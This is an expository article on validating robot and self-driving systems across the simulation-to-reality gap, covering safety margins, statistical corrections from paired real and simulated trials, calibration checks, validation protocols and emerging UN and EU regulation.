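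The measured gap between simulation and reality applies only to conditions like those in the trials. An earlier study of walking robots, *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), found that its method could distinguish environments by the size of the gap. A limit on the gap based on trials on a dry laboratory floor may therefore be too small for a wet one.

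### Training a robot to avoid uncertain physics

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) builds a safety margin into a robot's training without using real data. It starts with domain randomization, which trains a robot in many simulated environments with different values for properties such as friction and mass. Unsafe events add to a running total, and the robot has to keep the expected total below a limit.

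Ordinary domain randomization requires only that the average simulated cost stay within the limit, which can provably be unsafe even when every simulator is almost exact. Suppose one action leads to an unsafe state 51% of the time in every simulator and 52% of the time in reality. If the limit allows exactly 51% and this action earns the highest reward, the robot will learn to use it. With no safety margin, the robot passes in every simulator but exceeds the limit in reality.

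The size of the necessary margin follows from a bound on the real cost:

C_real ≤ C_sim + (γL / (1 − γ)) · D

Here D is the average distance between the simulated and real distributions of the robot's next state, and L is the most that its future cost can change per unit of change in its state. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, sets how much weight later costs get. If γ is 0.99 and L is 1, then γ/(1 − γ) is 99, and an average distance of only 0.01 per step could add almost 1 to the total cost. So when the effects of small physics errors can build up over a long run, the robot needs to pass the simulated test by a large margin.

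Nobody can calculate D without real data, so SPiDR estimates it by comparing simulated environments with different physics. At each training step, it applies the same action in several environments, measures how much the resulting states vary, and adds a penalty proportional to that variation. The robot learns to avoid movements whose outcome depends strongly on details such as the exact friction of the floor. In simulated tests, eight environments were enough to satisfy the safety constraint.

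The guarantee holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the true gap term. The proof assumes that real physics is close to the range covered by the simulators, and its bound includes a separate term for any mismatch that disagreement among the simulators does not reveal. If every simulator omits the play in a worn gear, they can all make the same wrong prediction, just as networks trained in the same simulator can. The proof also assumes that a small change in the robot's state causes only a limited change in its future cost. This can be a poor description of a robot near a ledge, where a centimeter determines whether it falls.

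As and colleagues tested SPiDR in five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a Unitree Go1 four-legged robot. SPiDR kept the measured cost within the limit on both. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both real robots.

The extra caution did not make the robots much worse at their tasks. The race car did better with SPiDR than with ordinary domain randomization, because the less cautious policy often overshot its target. The four-legged robot completed every trial without falling when it used SPiDR. With RAMU, another method designed for safe transfer, it followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. However, the researchers used RAMU's default settings.

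SPiDR limits the expected cost, so even a valid guarantee would allow an occasional serious failure if most runs had a low cost. The hardware trials were also too few to detect such failures reliably. A robot that has a serious accident in one run out of 20 would have a 60% chance of completing ten runs without a serious accident.

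## How can a few real trials correct many simulated ones?

Developers can correct the average result of a large simulated test by running a few scenarios in both simulation and reality and adding the average difference, real minus simulated, to that result. The corrected result is right on average even if the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator saves few real trials. In published tests, the method has reduced the number of real trials needed by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 80%.

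Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to combine a few reliable measurements with many machine-learning predictions, such as a few galaxies that people have classified by eye and many more that a network has classified. For a robot, simulated runs take the place of the predictions:

corrected average = average simulated score over N runs + average of (real score − simulated score) over n paired trials

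The paired scenarios and the other simulated ones must be random draws from the same population. The formula then adds the simulator's average once and subtracts it once, so the simulator's errors cancel on average and the real average remains. Unlike a safety margin, the correction does not require a limit on how much a single run can differ between simulation and reality.

### A hundred paired trials

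Suppose developers run a robot through 100 scenarios in simulation and in reality, with these results:

| | Succeeds in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in simulation | 68 | 16 |
| Fails in simulation | 4 | 12 |

The robot succeeded in 84 of 100 simulated runs and 72 of 100 real ones, so the simulator overestimated the success rate by 12 percentage points. In 10,000 further simulated runs, the robot succeeded 85% of the time. The corrected estimate is therefore 85 − 12 = 73%.

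This estimate is only slightly more precise than one from the 100 real trials alone. The difference between the real and simulated results is −1 in 16 pairs, +1 in four and 0 in the other 80. Its variance is 0.20 − 0.12², or about 0.186, so the correction has a standard error of √(0.186/100), or about 0.043. The further simulated runs add almost nothing to this standard error. Without the simulator, it would be √(0.72 × 0.28/100), or about 0.045. The 10,000 simulated runs therefore improve the estimate about as much as eight more real trials would.

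If simulation and reality agreed slightly less often, the correction would make the estimate less precise. Suppose the robot had succeeded in both environments in 66 scenarios, only in simulation in 18, only in reality in six, and in neither in ten. The success rates would still be 84% in simulation and 72% in reality, but the standard error of the corrected estimate would be 0.048, which is larger than the standard error from the real trials alone.

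### How much weight to give the simulator

An older method called control variates avoids this problem by applying only part of the correction:

estimate = real average + β · (simulated average over all further runs − simulated average in the pairs)

A weight β of 0 ignores the simulator, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. When simulated runs are plentiful, the best weight is

β = cov(real, simulated) / var(simulated)

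where the covariance measures how far the real and simulated scores rise and fall together across the paired trials. The variance of the estimate is then 1 − ρ² times what it would be with the real trials alone, where ρ is the correlation between the two scores.

In the example, the covariance is 0.68 − 0.72 × 0.84 = 0.075 and the variance of the simulated result is 0.134, so β is 0.56. The estimate becomes 72% + 0.56 × (85% − 84%), or about 72.6%. Since ρ is about 0.46, the variance of the estimate falls by 21% and its standard error falls to 0.040. Without the simulator, the developers would have needed about 126 real trials to reach this precision.

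Savings stay small until the correlation is quite high:

| Correlation ρ between paired scores | Variance left (1 − ρ²) | Paired trials that match 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 91 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 51 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 19 |

A consistent error in the simulator doesn't reduce the correlation ρ. If a simulator makes every stopping distance exactly one meter too short, ρ is 1 and a handful of paired trials can correct the error. But a simulator with the right average can be useless if its results don't rise and fall with the real ones from run to run.

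This correlation also differs from the correlations used to judge whether a simulator ranks robot policies correctly. *SceneRig* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a scene for simulation from a single image. Its tests used two policies and 100 real episodes on five tabletop tasks. Across the ten policy-task combinations, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.92, but individual outcomes matched in only 69% of episodes. If half the episodes had succeeded in each environment, 69% agreement would mean a ρ of 0.38, which would save only about 14% of real trials.

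### Savings on a physical robot arm

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) uses prediction-powered inference to evaluate a robot policy on a physical Franka Panda arm. Its method, SureSim, gives a confidence interval for the policy's average score, with a guarantee that holds even for few trials. The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from one photograph. The physical arm then tried to pick up and place the real objects, and a simulated arm tried the same with the 3D models.

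The first policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested whether it could handle other objects. It got partial credit for steps such as grasping the object without placing it. With 60 paired objects and 700 more simulated ones, the average width of the 90% confidence interval fell 14%, from 0.187 to 0.160. This was equivalent to saving just over 25% of the hardware trials. Each real score was an average over five starting positions, so the 60 paired scores took 300 runs of the physical arm.

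The paired scores had a correlation of 0.72, which under ideal conditions would have narrowed the interval by about 31%. SureSim applies the full correction instead of choosing the best weight, and its guarantee for small samples also widens the interval.

The researchers had to reduce the effect of chance to get even this correlation. The policy's actions are partly random, so a simulated run could fail just by chance where the real one succeeded. They gave both runs the same random seed. They also ran 20 simulations for each real starting position, moving the object slightly each time, and averaged the results. Averaging reduces the chance variation in the simulated score without another real trial.

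The second policy, π0, is a general-purpose model that the researchers trained further on seven objects. When the object could start in any of four positions, the correlation was 0.59 and SureSim saved over 20% of hardware trials. When they left out the fourth position, which was the hardest, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulated results reflected the fourth position's greater difficulty but did not predict which objects would cause trouble in the other three. A saving measured on a mix of easy and hard conditions may therefore not apply to a test with only easy ones.

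SureSim's intervals for π0 stopped shrinking after about 500 additional simulated runs, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 paired trials. A hedged version of SureSim also calculates an interval from the real trials alone and combines the two intervals, which limits the loss if the simulator is uninformative.

### Driving logs and a four-legged robot

The savings were much larger in a test on real driving. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used control variates with an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs recorded drives to estimate the average distance to the nearest vehicle and from the center of the lane. The test used 138 paired recordings and 781 further simulated scenes at intersections, and 75 paired recordings and 423 further simulated scenes on curvy roads.

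The correlations were above 0.9, and the variance of the estimates fell by 70% to 83%. For the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, the 138 pairs were as informative as 807 real recordings alone. The correlation there was 0.995, so the number of simulated scenes was the main limit on reducing the variance further. With unlimited simulation, the variance could have fallen by 99%.

This case was favorable because the simulator replayed the same roads with the same driving policy, and the distance to the nearest vehicle probably depends largely on where the other vehicles were in the recording. It is much harder to predict from a replay whether the car would collide in a rare emergency.

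The same method barely helped on a physical four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues gave the robot 200 velocity commands, measured how closely it followed each one for two seconds, and repeated the commands in simulation. The correlation between the real and simulated results was only 0.07, and the method reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%.

The paper then used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a function that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. On the remaining pairs, the correlation rose to 0.62. The best version, which used 40 pairs for training, reduced the variance by 6%. The paper equates this with 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the pairs used for training. Based on the variances in the paper's table, about 13 more real tests would have achieved the same reduction. The simulated error predicted the real error so poorly that much of the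 improvement may have come from the command, which is known without simulation.

A third test compared two kinds of simulation from the nuPlan driving dataset. Open-loop runs, in which other road users follow fixed paths, need less computing time than closed-loop runs and helped to estimate their results. In one type of scene, 350 closed-loop runs with this correction were as informative as 715 without it. Both kinds of run were simulated, so the test shows that the method can reduce computing time, but not that it can reduce road testing.

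Control variates are also less reliable in small samples, because developers have to estimate the variance from the same few pairs. If the estimate is too low, the confidence interval will be too narrow. Badithela and colleagues tested this with two versions of a simulator that differed in lighting, using one as a stand-in for reality. As they added simulated runs, the control-variate intervals contained the true average less often. SureSim's intervals are wider partly because they protect against this.

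### Correcting each scenario separately

A single average correction can be right overall but wrong for every kind of scenario. Suppose a third of a robot's trips are on wet ground, where the simulator overestimates success by 30 percentage points, and the rest are on dry ground, where it overestimates success by 3. The average correction is 12 points. Subtracting 12 points from every estimate leaves the estimate for wet trips 18 points too high and makes the estimate for dry trips 9 points too low.

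If developers predict each scenario's real result from its features, the corrections can differ between wet and dry ground. The remaining errors then vary less, which makes the overall estimate more precise. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to make these predictions from simulations, older versions of the software, or drives in other cities. It averages the network's predictions over many scenarios from the place where the robot will work, then adds the network's mean error on real trials it did not train on.

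X4Val doesn't need a simulated twin for each real trial, so it can use recordings that the paired methods would have to discard. In tests on driving and on physical robot arms, it reduced the variance by up to 38%, equivalent to running about 160 real trials instead of 100. The guarantee covers only the overall average, so the network could still be badly wrong about wet ground if opposite errors on dry ground cancelled this out.

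Both the real trials and the unlabelled scenarios must come from the place where the network will be used. Drives in another city can help train the network but can't replace the local trials that correct it.

### Betting on the next real trial

Nobody may have a simulator that matches the robot's task at all. Chen, Mahboob and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, use a bank of simulators that need not match it. They reduce each simulator to the mean and variance of the score it predicts. Before each real trial, their method combines these forecasts, giving more weight to simulators that predicted earlier trials well. It then bets on whether the next score will be above or below the current estimate. The size of the bet is

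b = λ · |m − τ| / v

up to a maximum of 1, where m is the combined forecast, v is its variance, τ is the current estimate, and λ sets how cautious the bets are. The final estimate is an average of the real scores, weighted by the bets.

Under this rule, the bets shrink as the estimate approaches the simulators' forecast, so later trials change the estimate less. This helps when the forecast is close to the truth but can do harm when it is not.

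Chen and colleagues tested the method on a small physical robot arm, an SO-ARM101, which had to move a bucket 102 millimeters. They used mathematical distributions with no connection to the robot as simulators. Most banks of these simulators gave a more accurate estimate of the placement error than a plain average of the same trials, but a bank skewed toward one end of the scale did not.

The 90 test sequences are weaker evidence than 90 independent ones would be, because they were overlapping stretches of the same 119 physical trials, which also supplied the reference value. Only three non-overlapping sequences of 30 trials would fit into 119. A second test used a Unitree G1 humanoid, but another simulation stood in for the real robot, with ten variants of the simulator as the bank.

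The method gives an estimate without a confidence interval. A follow-up by Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, supplies one by betting against every possible value of the real average. For a candidate success rate μ, the method starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. After each real trial, it multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(y − μ)

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is now the stake, which the simulators' forecast determines before the trial. If μ is the true success rate, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The 95% interval consists of the values whose wealth has stayed below 20.

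Suppose the robot's true success rate is well above a candidate rate of 50%, and it succeeds in every trial. If the simulators predict this and set a stake of 1, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and eight successes rule out 50%. With a stake of only 0.2, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.1, and it takes 32 successes. Bad simulators can therefore make the interval wide, but they can't make it invalid. Developers can also check the interval after every trial and stop when it is narrow enough.

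The tests included a physical humanoid that followed joystick commands, a four-legged robot that researchers struck with a pendulum, and recordings of a mobile robot arm. Across these and some synthetic tests, the intervals were 52% narrower on average than those of nine other methods. They were 32% narrower with at most 30 trials and 10% narrower with at most ten. These figures are averages over the nine methods, so the advantage over the best of them may be smaller.

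For the four-legged robot and the arm, the bank again contained only synthetic distributions. The improvement came from better betting, since the bank held no information about either robot. For the humanoid, three variants of a matching simulator did about as well overall as far larger synthetic banks and narrowed the interval sooner.

### What the paired trials must represent

The correction is valid only if the paired trials are typical of the scenarios it is applied to. In the example with 100 pairs, suppose the 10,000 further simulated runs had used easier objects and succeeded 95% of the time. The corrected estimate would be 83%, even though the robot's success rate on the original objects had not changed.

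The theory assumes that researchers choose the real trials at random from the simulated scenarios. SureSim's hardware test departed somewhat from this requirement because most of the simulated objects came from an online collection and had no physical copy. Badithela and colleagues removed simulated objects whose category or shape had no counterpart among the real ones, which makes a large bias less likely but does not rule it out.

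Test engineers also tend to choose scenarios because they look difficult. A developer who physically tested only the more uncertain half of the simulated passes from Stocco and colleagues' model car would estimate a failure rate of 50% for all the passes, when the true figure was 29%. Testing random samples of both the more and the less uncertain passes, and weighting the two results by group size, would give the right answer on average.

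Rare failures may not occur in the paired trials. If a robot fails once in 1,000 runs, it has a 90% chance of completing 100 real trials without a failure. If it also succeeds in all 100 simulated versions, every paired difference is zero, and the usual formula gives the correction a standard error of zero. The correction would look exact, although 100 pairs without a disagreement are consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to 3%, which is 30 times the failure rate the developers are trying to measure.

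A good average can also hide poor performance in a dangerous minority of cases. *Sim2Val* acknowledges both problems. It recommends separate tests for known types of failure and leaves estimating extreme outcomes to later work.

### Behavior that the trials never include

Paired trials correct the average for one version of a robot, but the correction may not carry over to the next version. *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) divides a simulator's error into a part that randomized trials can identify and a part that no further trials can reduce. The first part arises when the simulator is used in conditions that differ from those in the data it was fitted to. For example, if a warehouse floor has become smoother, trials at randomly chosen speeds can reveal the change, and engineers can update the friction value.

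The second part is a residual error in the simulator's parameters. It could arise, for example, if the simulator uses a single friction value for the whole floor, since no amount of data would make that value right for both carpet and tile. Prediction-powered inference can still correct the estimate of the robot's average score on such a floor, because it adjusts only the result and leaves the simulator unchanged.

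Randomization matters because ordinary runs show only the results of what the robot already does. In a revised version of the study, *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh and colleagues give the example of a shop that sells out of a product. The shop learns that customers wanted everything it had ordered, but not whether they would have bought more. Similarly, a robot that always slows down on ramps provides no evidence about driving on them at full speed. If an update makes it drive faster there, the old paired trials can't show whether the simulator is right about the higher speed.

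Trying unfamiliar actions has a downside, and it brings no benefit if the simulator was correct and conditions have not changed. In a simulated fleet of vending machines, experiments helped most when mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at many machines. When mistakes were cheap, no way of collecting data improved on the simulator's original policy by more than a few percent. The study examined how to choose actions, and none of its case studies involved physical robots.

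### Estimating calibration error and missed alarms

SureSim, Sim2Val, X4Val and the two betting methods estimate average scores such as task success or tracking error. None of these studies used its method to estimate a robot's real calibration error or a detector's real miss rate, although the same correction could apply to both.

A confidence interval for the success rate can't show whether the robot's confidence is calibrated, because the interval would be the same whatever confidence the robot reported before each run.

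The Brier score is the easiest measure of uncertainty to correct because it is an average over runs. Developers would compute the score for the simulated runs, then add the mean difference between real and simulated values in the paired trials. A team that already runs paired trials would only need to record the robot's confidence as well.

Expected calibration error (ECE) takes an extra step because it adds up absolute values. For each confidence bin, a run contributes its outcome minus its confidence if the confidence falls in that bin, and 0 otherwise. ECE averages the contributions to each bin over all runs, then sums the absolute values of those averages. Developers can correct each average before taking its absolute value. Suppose the average for the highest bin is −0.01 in simulation, and the paired trials show that it is 0.06 lower in reality. The corrected average is −0.07, so this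 bin adds 0.07 to the real ECE. The calculation works even if the robot's confidence falls in different bins in the simulated and real versions of a run.

ECE tends to be too high in small samples because it uses absolute differences between confidence and success rate. If a perfectly calibrated robot makes ten real runs at 80% confidence, its success rate will differ from 80% by about 10 percentage points on average. The correction does not remove this bias, and with a few dozen pairs spread over ten bins, the bias could be larger than the calibration error itself.

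Developers could test a hazard detector by staging the same hazards in simulation and on a test track. Suppose the detector misses 5% of 10,000 simulated hazards. Among 50 hazards staged both ways, it misses two in both environments, one only in simulation and seven only on the track. Its miss rate on these 50 is 12 percentage points higher on the track than in simulation, and adding that difference to the 5% gives a corrected estimate of 17%. The standard error is 5.4 percentage points, the same as for the 50 track trials alone, because the detector misses too few simulated hazards to indicate which real ones it will miss. Harder simulated hazards might be more informative, and the correction would account for their being harder than the real ones.

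## What should a validation protocol check before uncertainty is relied on?

Before relying on a machine's uncertainty, developers should check it on labelled real data from the place where the machine will work. They should check each important condition separately, with every threshold already fixed. A partly physical test can't replace this check, because its real parts may have little to do with the uncertainty.

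### What the driving studies compared

In their October 2026 mapping of 235 studies on the simulation-to-reality gap in driving, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 76% try to reduce the gap and 94% report some measurement or validation. But only 61 studies use more than one of the four families of measures listed earlier, and only three use all four. Sensor data are the most common subject, with 107 studies, while 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions.

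The mapping also records what each study compared its results with. Among studies whose method included steering and braking, 43% used a physical vehicle, sometimes a scale model, as a reference, and the share was the same for localization and for the control computer. For perception, road users and the scenario, the most common reference was recorded data, at 40% to 46%. Depending on the component, 16% to 22% of studies had no simulated, recorded or physical run to compare with.

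Including a physical component in a test does not show that simulated and real tests would lead to the same conclusion. Suppose a real car brakes for virtual pedestrians, and the test software gives it their exact positions. The test measures the stopping distance well, but it can't show whether the car's camera would have detected the pedestrians. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, permits this kind of idealized perception in its virtual tests. A good result in those tests therefore does not establish that a car's perception is robust.

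A more realistic simulator also doesn't necessarily give more reliable test results. Better images may leave a car's behavior unchanged, while a small delay can turn a test the car would have narrowly passed into a collision. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish how often paired runs pass in both environments, fail in both, or pass in only one, and to separate routine cases from those near the limit. To check uncertainty, researchers would also need to record the confidence, prediction set or alarm in every run.

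### Stages between simulation and release

Developers can replace simulated parts with real ones in stages, and each stage can reveal different problems with uncertainty.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal about uncertainty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Sensor data | Calibration, coverage and false alarms on real input | What happens after the system's own actions |
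| Hardware in the loop | Control computer, sometimes sensors | Whether uncertainty estimates are ready in time | Effects missing from the simulated input |
| Real vehicle with virtual actors | Vehicle, road and most of the image | Whether the car responds in time to a hazard | Confidence about real people |
| Closed track | Nearly everything, though a dummy may replace a person | Missed alarms for staged hazards | How varied and how common hazards are |
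| Silent running | Everything except the system's control of the car | Calibration at the deployment site | Situations that the system's own driving would create |
| Monitored release | Everything | Calibration in actual use | Silent failures, unless someone looks for them |

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real control computer to a simulated environment. This matters because some uncertainty methods need many calculations per image. The model car in *Mind the Gap!*, for example, used far fewer dropout samples per image than its simulated counterpart. A bench test could show how much using fewer samples changes the uncertainty estimates before the car moves. Of the 179 studies in the mapping that try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, only two model the computer's timing.

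In silent running, a person drives while the software processes live sensor data and records what it would have done. Some predictions can then be labeled with almost no human work. If the system gives a pedestrian a 20% chance of stepping into the road, the next few seconds show whether the pedestrian did. People still have to label what an image contains. Like any open-loop test, silent running does not test the system's confidence in situations that its own mistakes would lead to, because a competent driver keeps the car out of them.

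A monitored release removes this limit but introduces selection bias, because developers learn about crashes, alarms and complaints but usually not about silent failures. A developer who reviews only the alarms can estimate what share of them are false, but not how many hazards the detector missed. Measuring the miss rate also requires labeling a random sample of ordinary driving.

### Virtual pedestrians in front of a real car

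*Sim-on-Wheels* (Shen, Chandaka and colleagues, 2023) tested driving software in a small electric car on a closed track, with a safety driver at the wheel. The car's onboard computer drew virtual pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles into the camera images, and the software had to respond with the real brakes. The study compared a modular system, which detects objects, predicts their paths and then plans, with a single network that had learned to brake from human driving. The table shows how often each system hit something.

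| Scenario | Modular system | Single network |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 0% | 33% |
| Another vehicle runs a red light | 0% | 33% |
| Pedestrian crosses the road | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction | 96% | 58% |

In the last scenario, a human driver who watched the same altered video on a screen had a collision in 8% of runs.

The single network often braked too late, which Shen and colleagues had not often seen in offline tests. They suspect that the delays on the car differed from those in training. However, the test also added delay, because drawing the virtual hazards took 72 milliseconds per image with the single network and 98 with the modular system. They describe this as an increase of 18–21%, but those figures are roughly its share of the total delay, and the increase over the rest of the delay is 23–28%. At its top speed of 25 miles per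 hour, the car would travel 0.8 to 1.1 meters further during the added delay, so the test itself may have caused some of the collisions.

To check realism, the researchers replaced virtual obstacles with real ones in the same positions. The modular system stopped without a collision in both cases, but the car's final position differed by about 1.1 meters on average. The comparison used obstacles, although the highest collision rates involved pedestrians.

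Shen and colleagues did not measure confidence. A detector might outline a drawn pedestrian correctly but assign it lower confidence than a real one, and an out-of-distribution detector might flag the pedestrian just because it is drawn. Tests with virtual actors are therefore better suited to studying timing and braking than calibration.

### A protocol for the uncertainty itself

A useful protocol starts with a written claim that a test could show to be false. For example, the claim might be that in one named district, by day and by night, the detector's 90% prediction sets contain the true class for at least 88% of the pedestrians and cyclists within 50 meters. "The detector is well calibrated" is too vague to test. The claim also has to specify what the uncertainty is about. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish confidence in an estimate of physical performance from the probability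 that a simulated and a physical test would agree. Both differ from the confidence a car reports while driving.

Developers need labelled real data from the deployment site that nobody has used to train the network, adjust the simulator or fit a correction. They should split these data into calibration and final test sets by drive or by day. Splitting by frame will put nearly identical images in both sets and make the result look better than it should.

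No single measure is enough for the final test. A detector that labels almost nothing can have a very low calibration error, and coverage can meet a 95% target while badly missing an 80% target. Argüello Ron and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy, calibration, emission coverage and prediction sets together. The final test should also report alarm rates.

| What to measure | Problem it can reveal |
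|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier score, with accuracy | Confidence that does not match how often the system is right |
| Coverage at several targets, such as 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% | A shift that one target would miss |
| Average set size and share of empty sets | Sets that are too large to use or fit no answer |
| Emission coverage | Parts of the scene that the system no longer labels |
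| True and false positive rates, with false alarms per hour | Missed hazards and too many interruptions |

Developers should also decide in advance what to do about each bad result. For their search-and-rescue robot, Argüello Ron and colleagues suggest correcting the terrain classifier's confidence and calling for help when its prediction set contains more than one terrain. If the detector stops labelling most of the scene, the robot should reject the detector's output and switch to a fallback.

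Each measure should be reported separately for every important condition. Suppose 95% of a detector's cases occur by day, with 92% coverage, and 5% occur at night, with 52% coverage. Overall coverage is 90%, so the detector meets a 90% target while missing nearly half of the true answers at night. A random sample of 865 cases would include only about 43 at night, so the estimate of night coverage would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Developers should therefore collect extra night cases and weight them correctly when they calculate overall coverage.

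The team has to fix all thresholds, including the pass mark, before anyone looks at the final test data. Suppose it tries ten versions of a detector, all with coverage that is too low, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be about 40%. Testing every version on the same images makes the results less independent and the chance somewhat lower, but the best version's score would still tend to be too high.

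### How many real cases the test needs

The number of cases for a coverage estimate follows from the usual formula for a proportion:

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected coverage, d is the acceptable error in either direction, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For coverage of 90% and an error of 2 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 865 independent cases. Reducing the error to 1 point would take about 3,460 cases. Achieving 2-point precision in each of five conditions would take about 4,300 in total.

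Deciding whether a detector passes takes more data than estimating its coverage. Suppose a detector passes only if the test shows, with 95% confidence, that its coverage exceeds 88%. With 865 cases, a detector whose true coverage is 90% would pass only slightly more than half the time. Raising its chance of passing to 90% would take about 2,100 cases.

These numbers assume independent cases, which consecutive video frames are not. If a camera records 30 frames of the same cyclist, they share the same light, clothing and background. A standard correction multiplies the required number of frames by

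1 + (m − 1) · r

where m is the number of frames per encounter and r is the correlation between results within an encounter. With 30 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 15.5. The developer then needs about 13,400 frames from roughly 450 different encounters, and 865 frames from 29 cyclists would be far too few.

When Argüello Ron and colleagues resampled whole images instead of separate patches, their confidence intervals became about three times as wide. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, this is equivalent to losing about eight-ninths of the data. Drives on the same day or robots in the same building also share conditions, so developers should resample the largest group whose members do.

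### Checking again after a change

A validation result can become invalid when developers retrain the network, replace a camera or move the machine to another site. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that earlier evidence may still support some claims after such a change, but not others. They call for methods that show which claims need new paired tests, so that developers can run those tests and keep the evidence that still applies. This would be easier if developers recorded which tests support each claim and which versions of the software and simulator those tests used.

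A fairly small recheck can catch a large drop in coverage. Suppose a developer labels 100 new independent cases after each update and investigates if 84 or fewer of the 90% sets contain the true label. If coverage has fallen to 80%, this rule triggers an investigation about 87% of the time. If coverage is still 90%, the rule triggers one about 4% of the time. A fall to 87% would usually go unnoticed, so a small recheck can't replace a full test after a major change.

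Changes in the surroundings are harder to notice than software updates because they have no version number. A monitor can compare new sensor data with old data, but new conditions do not always change the system's behavior, and a dangerous change may barely affect an overall measure. Regularly labelling new cases from the site is therefore useful even when the software has not changed.

### What the rules require

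In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It adopted two texts. The first is Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Only the second, a UN Regulation provisionally numbered 185, will lead to vehicle approvals that countries recognize from each other, and it is not yet in force. A notice dated July 30 gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

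The global regulation requires virtual, track and real-world testing, a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a web entry that tracks vehicle rules. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Both texts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

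For virtual tests, regulators use a credibility assessment to judge whether a simulator is good enough to support the manufacturer's conclusions. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that the UN's guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion about scenarios outside that comparison. An amendment that GlobalAutoRegs lists among the June documents requires manufacturers to record the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (the simulator and the software connected to it). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the European Commission proposed an explanation of the draft UN Regulation in April under which assessors could run confirmatory tests virtually if the toolchain is suitable. A confirmatory test that uses the manufacturer's simulator could repeat that simulator's mistakes.

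Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, sets criteria for assessing manufacturers' validation results, particularly those from virtual toolchains (recital 5). The UN's regulation on driver-assistance systems, available on EUR-Lex, has an annex with principles for credibility assessment.

US federal policy is less definite. At a UN meeting in January 2026, the US representative announced a plan to publish the draft global regulation for public comment, which by itself requires nothing of manufacturers. In the case involving Waymo cars and school buses, federal regulators acted through a recall and investigations after the cars were on the road.

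None of these provisions and summaries mentions calibrated confidence, the coverage of prediction sets or the miss rate of a vehicle's alarms. Such requirements may still exist, since a summary can leave out details. But the uncertainty that regulators discuss most directly is about the simulator. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues in UN talks on letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle rules.

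A safety case could still require calibrated uncertainty indirectly. If a manufacturer argues that a car is safe because it stops when its confidence falls, the manufacturer needs evidence that confidence falls before a failure. The same applies under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, which is also based on a safety case and does not prescribe a fixed set of tests. A manufacturer that does not cite confidence in its argument would have much less reason to test it.

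Argüello Ron and colleagues similarly argue that operators can't interpret a robot's output properly unless its developer discloses calibration and emission coverage. This is their reading of the purpose of the EU's AI Act, which requires transparency and appropriate accuracy for high-risk systems. They do not claim that the Act legally classifies their prototype as high-risk.

### How much real testing is enough?

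The main argument for more real testing is that tests in simulation can't show what the simulator leaves out. The late braking in *Sim-on-Wheels* rarely appeared offline, and the simulated model car passed many laps with altered brightness that the physical car failed. A missed failure is worse than a false alarm, because it can put a dangerous car on the road.

Opponents of heavier testing can argue that road tests are dangerous and that proving a low fatality rate requires driving enormous distances. Closed tracks reduce the danger, but they are expensive and offer little variety, and it would be unethical to test whether a car stops by sending a real child in front of it.

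These objections are much weaker for common uncertainty checks than for fatality rates. If a car meets a pedestrian or cyclist every 2 kilometers, it will have 865 encounters in about 1,700 kilometers. A person can do all the driving while the software runs in the background, so the test adds little danger to ordinary driving. Labelling accounts for most of the cost. When developers also have many simulated runs, the estimators for paired trials can sometimes reduce the number of real cases needed.

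The objections still apply to rare hazards. If a hazard appears once every 10,000 kilometers, collecting 865 examples would take about 8.65 million kilometers. Developers can stage some of these hazards on a track with dummies, but the results will apply only to hazards like those they staged. If they can't test a condition well enough, they can leave it out of the claim and keep the machine from operating in it.
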